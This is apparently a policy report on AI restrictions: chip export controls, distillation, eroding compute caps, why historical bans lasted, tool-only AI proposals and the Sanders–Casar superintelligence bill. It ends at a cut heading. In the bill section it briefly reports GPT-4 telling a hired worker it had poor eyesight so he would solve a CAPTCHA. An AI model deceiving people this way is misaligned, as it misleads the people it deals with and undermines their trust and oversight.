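The Chinese company DeepSeek provides evidence both for and against export controls. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Yet that December it released V3, which competed with the best American models and was trained on only 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The controls probably pushed DeepSeek to use its chips more efficiently, but the company also benefited from a gap in the rule that officials took a year to close.

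Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Nobody can observe how long the gap would have been without export controls. American companies also had more money and an early lead, while Chinese companies used stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips. The controls probably delayed Chinese developers by some months and made their work more expensive, but did not keep them from the frontier for long.

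The controls have also encouraged Chinese substitutes for American chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese chips taking over the market that Nvidia hoped to recover. American encryption companies complained about the same effect of export controls in the 1990s. However, a new chip industry is much harder to build than an encryption program, and the ban on EUV machines makes it harder still.

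### Distillation

A developer short of chips can also learn from a competitor's model through *distillation*, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, but took only 3% as much computing power to train, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

In January 2025, DeepSeek compared distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning as ways to train a medium-sized model with 32 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems from a difficult American high school mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model on answers from its much larger R1, the model solved about 73%.

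In that case the company owned the teacher model, but the dispute between American and Chinese companies is about distillation without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Chip controls cannot prevent this, because the American company's chips do the heavy computation. A developer can close suspicious accounts, but it has to tell them apart from the accounts of ordinary customers who also ask many questions.

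Distillation weakens a limit on one country's chips much more than it would weaken a worldwide cap. A student model usually catches up with its teacher model but seldom goes far beyond it, so somebody must first train a strong teacher. If every country enforced the cap, there would be no stronger teacher to distill from. Until that happens, lawmakers can also consider the teacher's training when deciding which distilled models to regulate. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

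### How a fixed cap erodes

Even a cap that everyone obeyed would permit more capable models each year, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor *k* each year. After *t* years, a fixed cap *C* permits a model as capable as one that would have needed

*C* × *k*^*t*

when the cap began. To hold ability constant, lawmakers would have to lower the cap to *C* / *k*^*t*.

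In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated *k* at about 10, with an 80% chance that it was between 2 and 50. This is separate from the price of running a finished model, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) found to be falling five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition. If *k* is 10, then after two years a cap of 10^26 FLOP would permit what needed 10^28 FLOP when the cap was set. The table shows how low the cap would have to be to prevent this.

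| Years since the cap began | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 10^23 | 8 × 10^20 |

With *k* = 10, lawmakers would have to halve the cap about every three and a half months, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 10^23 FLOP in three years. At 40% of top speed, about 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips need a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, and officials can find a data center of that size. But eight H100s, which fit in a single server, can perform 10^23 FLOP in a year, so inspectors would then have to look for individual servers.

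Estimates of *k* vary widely because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use. The estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is near the top of the range, while Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6 when data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI's estimate may already be out of date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. Better methods or larger training runs might explain this.

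The same arithmetic helps explain the Chinese record. If *k* is 10 and methods spread quickly, a developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power can match the leader's model about seven months later. Export controls that leave a rival with fewer chips therefore delay it, but only while the leader keeps using more chips.

### Lowering the cap and buying time

Defenders of caps reply that the limit can be changed. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could revise it regularly and lower it whenever a model reached a known level of ability with less computing power than before. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a new vote on the whole law. Members of the Montreal Protocol tightened their limits on CFCs in a similar way.

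A lower cap would do little harm to the leading companies, since they could still train models as capable as the previous year's. It would hurt developers who lacked the newest methods and so needed more computing power for the same result, such as universities and small companies. Regulators would also face pressure to raise the cap, because more developers can afford to exceed it as chips become cheaper.

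A cap on computing power slows progress even as efficiency gains erode it. Computing power for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency also improves tenfold a year (*k* = 10), effective computing power grows fiftyfold a year. Under a fixed cap, it would grow only tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, progress would continue at about 60% of its former pace.

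Officials could hold AI ability constant by repeatedly lowering the cap, until the permitted training runs became too small to find. If they could monitor training down to 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the original cap, this would work for three years with *k* = 10, ten years with *k* = 2, and less than two years with *k* = 50. Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Restricting research would require officials to monitor researchers as well as buildings, and would work far less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

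A cap might itself slow improvement in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important advances save more computing power in larger training runs. For example, switching from an older design to the transformer, which modern language models use, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 in a very small run and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times as large. If developers could not build larger models, they would gain less from these advances, and *k* would fall. But the experiments were tiny, and the researchers had to extrapolate a very long way to reach modern models. Epoch AI also points out that models improved in the year before its estimate without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

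Another answer is to limit a result of training instead of the computing power used. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, November 2026), proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Each company could promise not to go below an agreed loss until it was better at understanding and monitoring its models. New methods that save computing power would not weaken this limit, because they would also lower the loss.

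Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that companies limited in pretraining would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. They could also use the delay to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

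## What separated restrictions that lasted from those that did not

The restrictions described so far lasted from 11 days to more than half a century. The table compares them on features that might explain the difference. The ratings are this report's own judgments, and people who know a case well could reasonably dispute some of them.

| Restriction | Binding? | Who could break it alone | Chokepoint | Would outsiders notice? | Cost of complying, and substitutes | How long it lasted |
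|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of AI products | No, mostly a default | Any developer, or any user with a scaffold | None | Products yes, private scaffolds no | High; no equal substitute | About 4 months after ChatGPT's launch |
| Withholding of GPT-2 | No | Any skilled group with about $50,000 | None | Yes | Low | 6 months until an equivalent appeared |
| Private voice cloners | No | Each company, for its own model | None | Yes | Low | Open-ended |
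| Limited access to Mythos-class models | No | Anthropic | Anthropic's servers | Yes | High; a version with safeguards | 2 months; hacking limits at least 6 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | No | Anthropic | None | Partly | Potentially very high; none | 29 months |
| OpenAI's training halts | No | OpenAI | None | Poorly | High; none | Days to weeks |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic's servers | Mostly | High; rival models | 18 days |
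| US reporting rule for large training runs | Yes | Any frontier developer | Large data centers | Partly | Low | Under 15 months |
| US chip export controls | Yes | Any smuggler, on a small scale | A few chip suppliers | Partly | High for sellers; weaker chips | 4 years so far, with reversals |
| US rules for select agents | Yes | Any laboratory | Partial | Only through inspections or an outbreak | Moderate; research continues | Decades, with leaks |
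| Smallpox at two sites | Agreed, but no international penalty | Either site | Two freezers, until DNA synthesis | Partly | Low | About 40 years |
| Flu researchers' pause | No | Any leading flu laboratory | None | Probably | Moderate; other research | About a year |
| US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Yes, for funded work | Any funded laboratory | Federal grants | Partly | High for a few laboratories | 3 years |
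| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, but weakly enforced | Any member | None | Rarely | Low for most armies | 51 years, with a huge violation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Any member | Partial | Large stockpiles yes, small ones no | Low; other weapons | 29 years, with violations |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Any member able to make bomb material | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Usually | High for threatened countries; allies' protection | 56 years, with a few failures |
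| New START | Yes | Either country | None | Yes, during inspections | Low | 15 years, then expired |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Any country with a CFC plant | A few chemical companies | Yes | Moderate; good substitutes | 37 years, with one known major violation |
| US encryption export limits | Yes | Anyone with a copy | None | Rarely | High; none of equal strength | About 8 years after the 40-bit limit |

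### Features that went with endurance

Seven of these restrictions lasted more than ten years: the select agent rules, the smallpox arrangement, the three weapons conventions, New START and the Montreal Protocol. Governments set all seven, by law or by agreement with one another. No AI company's restraint could have lasted that long, because the oldest in the table dates from 2019. How these restraints ended is more informative, because in each case the company, or a few outsiders, could end the restraint without anyone else's permission.

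The restrictions that lasted had governments behind them and let most people comply while still getting most of what they wanted. Biologists kept their research, households kept their refrigerators, and countries without nuclear weapons could still build nuclear power stations. The encryption limits and the order against Anthropic were also binding, but they left no such option for people who wanted strong encryption or an AI agent. The encryption limits gave way within a decade, and the order lasted 18 days.

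Chokepoints and visibility seem to affect how well people obey a restriction more than how long it stays in force. The US government had nearly complete control over Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers, yet its order was among the shortest-lived restrictions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has neither a chokepoint nor inspectors, has outlasted most of the others despite the Soviet violation. Under the Montreal Protocol, monitoring helped end illegal production of CFC-11.

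Whether a restriction lasts also depends on who can lift it. One commerce secretary could end the controls on Anthropic, and one president could revoke the reporting rule, even though complying with it cost companies little. No single official could abolish the limits on CFCs for the whole world.

Several cases do not fit these patterns. Companies kept voice cloners private without any law requiring it, probably because they had little to gain from selling them. The smallpox arrangement has held for four decades without an international penalty for violating it. New START had only two parties, imposed little burden on either and had good inspections, but it also had an expiry date, and relations between the two countries had collapsed by then.

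The comparison may also exaggerate what law can do. Governments are more willing to ban things that people can do without, and those bans are also more likely to last. With 19 cases, chosen because good records exist, nobody can tell how much of a restriction's survival is due to the law and how much to people not needing what it restricted.

### Technologies that people gave up

Famous cases may also make restraint look rarer than it is. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Matthijs Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but seldom hear about technologies that nobody built. Those who do hear of an abandoned project often assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had thought they could.

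Maas's survey includes many forgotten examples. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In England, investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

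These examples show that people do not build every promising technology, but most are weak precedents for restricting AI. Governments dropped many because of cost or infighting, and Maas finds only a few cases in which concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been a real motive. Many were government projects that ended when one government stopped paying. Maas concedes that AI lacks several features that aided restraint in the past, such as a single institution in control, strong public dislike, and a long development period with nothing profitable to sell.

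The research group AI Impacts has looked for closer precedents. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on others. The group has investigated three cases so far, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more candidates, including CFCs and the genetic engineering of humans.

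One of the three is geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa puts the possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most of the experiments needed before it could be used.

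Another case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines to the public more than a month sooner, but the first COVID-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. According to Korzekwa, regulators are this cautious partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

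The third case is nuclear power. No American reactor that began construction after 1978 was finished until 2023, according to figures in Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts. Heninger argues that regulation can stop progress in one industry for about 50 years while the rest of society carries on as usual. He also thinks preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because a country that copies a technology already knows that it works.

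Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was really tempted in these cases. The benefits of a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine would have gone mostly to the public, and no company could have collected more than a small part of them. AI companies, by contrast, can charge their users directly. Nuclear power is a better match because utilities could sell the electricity, but they could also generate it from coal or gas, so the public gave up only one way of making a product, as it did with CFCs.

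### What protesters achieved

Public opposition was important in several of these cases. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates that protests raised the probability that a Harvard geoengineering experiment would be cancelled by 30 to 60 percentage points, and the probability of Europe's effective moratorium on new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50 points. Its estimates are lower for Germany's nuclear phase-out (10 to 30 points) and the tightening of the Montreal Protocol (1 to 10 points).

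These numbers are educated guesses. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case, had taken part in AI protests himself, and chose cases in which a movement might have succeeded. Genetically modified crops in Europe are still an important example because large companies wanted to sell them and no disaster had discredited them. Public opinion turned against them within about three years, and Europe now grows about 0.05% of the world's total. But European shoppers could easily buy ordinary food instead.

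Geoengineering is a less encouraging precedent for restricting AI. The experiments that protesters stopped were early-stage university projects with little money at risk. Harrison suggests that the best time for similar protests against AI might have been the 2010s, when he thinks universities still dominated the research.

### What studies of treaties found

Steven Hoffman and colleagues took a more systematic approach in a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for studies measuring a treaty's effects and found 224, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. About 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

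Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The researchers found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Some treaties may have done harm. For example, child labor appeared to increase after countries joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only feature of treaty design associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This counts against AI agreements that would rely on reporting or inspections without penalties. Inspections may still be necessary, because governments cannot punish violations they have not detected. The Montreal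 Protocol fits the finding on enforcement well, because its members combined monitoring with restrictions on trade with non-members.

The negative result is easy to overstate. To compare outcomes as different as pollution and child labor, the researchers converted each estimate to a z-statistic, which is

*z* = estimated effect / standard error,

where the standard error measures the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 10%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and another cuts it by 40%, with a standard error of 20. Their z-statistics are 2.5 and 2, so the treaty with the smaller effect scores higher because researchers measured it more precisely. A low average can therefore reflect uncertain data as well as useless treaties, and it can hide a success as large as the phase-out of CFCs. The studies also could not randomly assign countries to treaties,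 so enforcement might go with success because governments accept penalties only when they already intend to comply.

Treaties also seemed to work better when fewer countries negotiated them, which would favor an AI agreement that began with the United States and China, the two leading developers. The treaties' effects looked larger just after signing than at later legal stages. Nautilus quotes Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, as suggesting that the negotiations and the publicity around them may matter more than the law that follows.

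### Human cloning and gene editing

Human reproductive cloning tests whether restraint can last without a physical chokepoint. In 1996 Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method. Nobody has shown that a cloned human being exists. Many countries ban reproductive cloning of humans, though the United States has no federal law specifically against it.

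Inherited gene editing is a less clear case. It changes an embryo's DNA so that the resulting child and that child's descendants carry the change. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited. He served three years in jail and China changed its law, according to Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025). No other scientist appears to have announced such a birth since.

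Lack of money or equipment would not stop many people. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports one entrepreneur's estimate that editing an embryo might cost only a few thousand dollars. A secret case would also be hard to detect, and the world learned about the twins because He Jiankui wanted recognition. But doctors and scientists could lose the licenses, grants and reputations they depend on. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the most precise editing methods, also forbids licensees to use them to alter inherited human DNA.

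The temptation to edit embryos has been weak so far because couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents whose embryos would all be affected. Editing is also unreliable. An edit may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and doctors can safely test only a few cells before starting a pregnancy.

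The restraint is now under more pressure. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes work with a newer technique that may make edited embryos feasible. At least three start-ups have formed to pursue this. Two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have closed, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The third, Preventive, has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal, according to a reporter who spoke to KQED. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that a founder of Manhattan Genomics has since started Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

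Opponents of gene-edited babies are organizing too. Three associations that promote cell and gene therapies have called for a ten-year worldwide ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. A scandal over edited babies could damage their members' whole field.

Cloning and gene editing show that laws and professional norms can hold back a cheap technology for years, even when a determined scientist could break the rules. They do not show whether those restraints would hold if the technology were safe and parents wanted it badly. Some enthusiasts hope to use gene editing to make children more intelligent, and embryo screening would be a much poorer way to do that. AI is already in high demand, and a hobbyist can build an agent without a hospital, license or scientific reputation.

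### What the failure of isolation shows

The pessimistic argument was that commercial incentives ended AI isolation, and that other restrictions will fail too because they face the same incentives.

Isolation was a restriction only in a loose sense, because it was mostly a default that any developer or user could override. The claim that commercial incentives ended it is sounder.

Other restrictions would also face commercial pressure, but that does not mean they will all fail, because similar pressure has produced different outcomes. Chinese foam makers had a commercial reason to keep using CFC-11, yet most of the illegal production stopped once the government acted.

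The failure of isolation is only weak evidence that binding rules would fail too. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that no restriction on AI can survive commercial pressure, and a 50% chance that only voluntary ones must fail. If isolation had a 95% chance of failing in the first case and 90% in the second, its failure raises the probability of the first from 50% to only 95 / (95 + 90), or about 51%.

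Now suppose the choice is between the view that no restriction can survive and the view that companies will keep costly limits voluntarily. If isolation had a 95% chance of failing on the first view and only a 20% chance on the second, its failure lowers the probability of the second view from 50% to 20 / (20 + 95), or about 17%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two results does not depend on their exact values. The end of isolation is strong evidence against relying on voluntary defaults but weak evidence against laws.

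### Commercial pressure on legislators

The best reply to this reasoning is that companies also put pressure on legislators. A developer that connects its model to the internet for profit can spend some of that profit on lobbyists, campaign donations and advertisements. Legislatures may then never enact a restriction that would have lasted.

Companies already have good access to lawmakers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Barnett expects companies to grow more influential as AI does, and suggests that they could use their own models for political persuasion. He also warns that voters may oppose limits as they come to depend on AI at work and at home. By that account, the popularity that ended AI's isolation would also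 make restrictions harder to pass each year.

Governments, for their part, fear falling behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* observed in 2025 that both American and Chinese lawmakers appeared to be retreating from more ambitious rules because of this fear.

Pressure can also weaken or later reverse a law. President Trump narrowed his June executive order on AI after technology executives reportedly objected, and his administration loosened the chip controls after lobbying by Nvidia. Treaties are vulnerable too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed arms and environmental agreements and found that they mainly set out how a dissatisfied country may leave. The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change took effect on January 27, 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*.

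This objection also exposes a bias in the table, which leaves out restrictions that companies or governments blocked before anyone adopted them. Maas is right that people overlook technologies nobody built, and they overlook these blocked restrictions too. For example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, which was never adopted. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* draws the lesson that a new technology can briefly make ambitious rules politically possible, although most such proposals fail.

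But commercial pressure on lawmakers has limits. Companies do not always oppose restrictions that also bind their competitors. DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs once it expected to sell the replacements, and OpenAI's leaders have asked for shared safety standards. Companies can also lobby hard and lose, as biotechnology companies did in Europe over genetically modified crops. Once a statute exists, its defenders have a further advantage because opponents need a majority to repeal it.

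Commercial incentives are thus a better reason to doubt that governments will adopt a strict limit on AI than to doubt that such a limit could work. Still, if a well-designed law had a 70% chance of lasting once passed but only a 10% chance of passing, its chance of success would be just 7%. None of the long-lived restrictions took away a popular product with no good substitute, so they give little guidance about a law that would.

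## Laws that would allow only tool or question-answering AI

A law that permitted only tool AI or oracles would take away the agents that people now pay to write software, shop and book trips. An oracle can only tell people how to do these things themselves. The idea of building only tool AI or oracles is older than these agents, and most of its early supporters were not proposing a law.

### From Google Maps to Scientist AI

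Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the research group that Yudkowsky had helped to found. His example was Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it, but lets the driver ignore it. An agent would calculate the same result and then act on it. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could work like Google Maps, so that people could review its advice before acting on it. In his account, a tool and an agent differ only in the last step, which is why it later proved so easy to turn tools into agents.

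Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made a broader case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and computing power. One service might design a circuit and another test it. Together, such services could do everything people want from a superintelligent agent, including improving AI itself. Drexler accepted that some services might be agents, but he saw no need for a single general agent with long-term goals.

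In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer is. The system would have no goals in the outside world. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating whether an action proposed by another AI would do harm.

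The guardrail would consider every plausible theory, not only the likeliest. Suppose Scientist AI gives one theory a 90% chance of being true and a rival theory 10%. If the first is true, the proposed action has a 1% chance of causing harm, and if the second is true, 50%. The overall probability of harm is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or about 6%.

With a limit of 2%, a system that used only the more likely theory would allow the action, while Scientist AI would block it. But a guardrail for agents is useful only if agents exist, so Bengio's proposal is compatible with permitting them.

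Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should stop developers from building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties, such as a program that predicts protein shapes, which is intelligent but narrow, or a self-driving car, which is autonomous but can only drive. He would enforce this rule with licensing, strict liability for developers and a cap on computing power. The early chatbots were general and fairly intelligent but had little autonomy, so the rule would have allowed them until somebody added a scaffold.

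### Why tools became agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen predicted that agents would outcompete tool AIs. He argued that agents have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for a person to approve every step. He also argued that they learn better, because the methods that teach a system to choose actions can also teach it which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up.

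A system can learn from far fewer tests if it chooses them itself. Suppose it has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it picks each test temperature, it can halve the remaining range every time, so ten tests narrow the range to about one degree (1,000 / 2^10). If the temperatures are random instead, the gap around the answer after *n* tests averages roughly 2,000 / *n* degrees, so the system needs about 2,000 tests to do as well.

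The economic argument has proved right, since companies and hobbyists began turning chatbots into agents within months of ChatGPT's launch. The argument about learning held up less well at first, because the models behind early chatbots got most of their ability by predicting existing human text, which they had no part in choosing. Since 2024, however, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, so models increasingly learn from the results of their own attempts. Drexler's forecast was also only half right, because companies built general models that perform many services instead of a separate system for each.

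There are good replies to Gwern. A system that chooses its own experiments does not need a bank account, or any aim beyond finding the melting point, so a law could allow choices made during learning and still forbid actions in the outside world. Tools also stay competitive when checking an answer is quick compared with acting on it, as when a doctor reviews a marked X-ray. Gwern's economic argument explains why companies competing with users of agents would not stick to tools by choice. If a law bound all of them, the remaining pressure would come from other countries and from people willing to break the law.

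### Legal definitions of an agent

A law that allowed only tool or question-answering AI would have to define an agent. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven laws, policy documents and industry frameworks with technical documentation from six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud. It found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in any major treaty, statute or regulation. The EU AI Act, for example, covers agents under a general definition of AI systems with "varying levels of autonomy".

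According to Osmond and Jego, many of the official descriptions identify agency by the wrong features. The G7's principles single out the most advanced models, but an older, smaller model can do real damage if a scaffold runs it in a loop and lets it change a database, while a huge model that answers one question takes no action. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several smaller agents, which would exclude a single program that finds, books and pays for a trip.

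Osmond and Jego also object to treating autonomy as a scale. They argue that a system that acts in a loop differs in structure from one that answers once, and that a rule covering only highly autonomous systems would exempt simpler agents that already plan and act.

Their own definition would cause problems in court, however. It covers systems that pursue goals through many steps and outside tools "with minimal human intervention", and what counts as minimal is again a matter of degree. It also describes an agent as operating within its instructions and guardrails, so a defendant whose system had ignored its guardrails could argue that the system was not an agent.

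They also overemphasize the scaffold. Running GPT-2 in the same loop would accomplish almost nothing, and developers now train models specifically to use tools, so an agent's abilities depend partly on the model's weights. A sound legal definition would probably have to mention both the scaffold and the weights.

Textbook definitions of an agent don't help much either. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a standard textbook that defines agents as programs that, among other things, persist over a long period and both create and pursue goals. Most commercial agents get their goals from a user and stop when the task is done, so a company could plausibly deny that its product meets this definition.

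### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent American bill to ban a type of AI defines that type by its abilities and rarely uses the word "agent". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outdoes people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. The bill would also halt development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written rules.

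The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording could have covered Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, the day Sanders announced the plan. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI roughly as capable as people at most intellectual work. Under the later wording, a model that only equals people is not superintelligent.

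But a second prohibition in the bill covers much more. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

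Existing frontier models would very probably be illegal under this list. In a press release that Schlangen quotes, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Even older models can deceive. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a worker it had hired online that it was a person with poor eyesight, so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots.

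A company could argue that its product lacks a forbidden trait because safeguards block it. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes hacking requests to a weaker model. Safeguards like this might keep the product on sale within the law, but not the company, because Anthropic would still possess the unrestricted model and the ban extends to internal use. The word "possess" could also make the ban apply to hobbyists who keep a copy of a capable open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

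The bill could therefore allow some agents and ban some tools, so it is not a tool-only law. A modest agent that books train tickets could remain legal if it had none of the six traits. An oracle that outperformed people in most fields would be banned even if it only answered questions. Bengio's Scientist AI would also be illegal if it worked well enough to greatly speed up AI research. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, another American bill, gives autonomy a larger role. It defines superintelligence partly by the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. It would require testing before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day, rather than ban such systems outright.

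### Bans that come too late

A ban defined by what a system might eventually do is hard to enforce in time. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* criticizes proposals to prohibit whatever could lead to human extinction, because regulators and courts would have to act before the harm occurs. The lawyer recommends strict liability, which applies regardless of the developer's intent, and precise thresholds for dangerous steps along the way, as in nuclear treaties.

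Half of the Sanders and Casar definition has this defect, because no regulator could safely test whether a system can disempower humanity. The sponsors evidently added six precursor traits so that officials could act earlier. These traits are more concrete, but the phrase that introduces them, "could lead to", still depends on a prediction. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, as the Supreme Court did in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) with a clause about crimes that present "a serious potential risk" of injury. The listed traits might survive such a challenge even if the general phrase did not.

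Precise thresholds also have a drawback, because companies can design around them. If a tool-only law defined an agent as a system that takes more than ten actions without human approval, a developer could ask the user to click "continue" after every ten. A 200-step task would then need 20 clicks. At three seconds each, the user would spend one minute supervising, probably without reading anything.

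*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to confront superintelligence, called for "a more measured approach". In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which he hoped some Republicans might support. That bill would still need to define such AI, and Schlangen points out that the current bill uses "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. A British bill to ban superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

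### Who breaks the law when a user adds a loop

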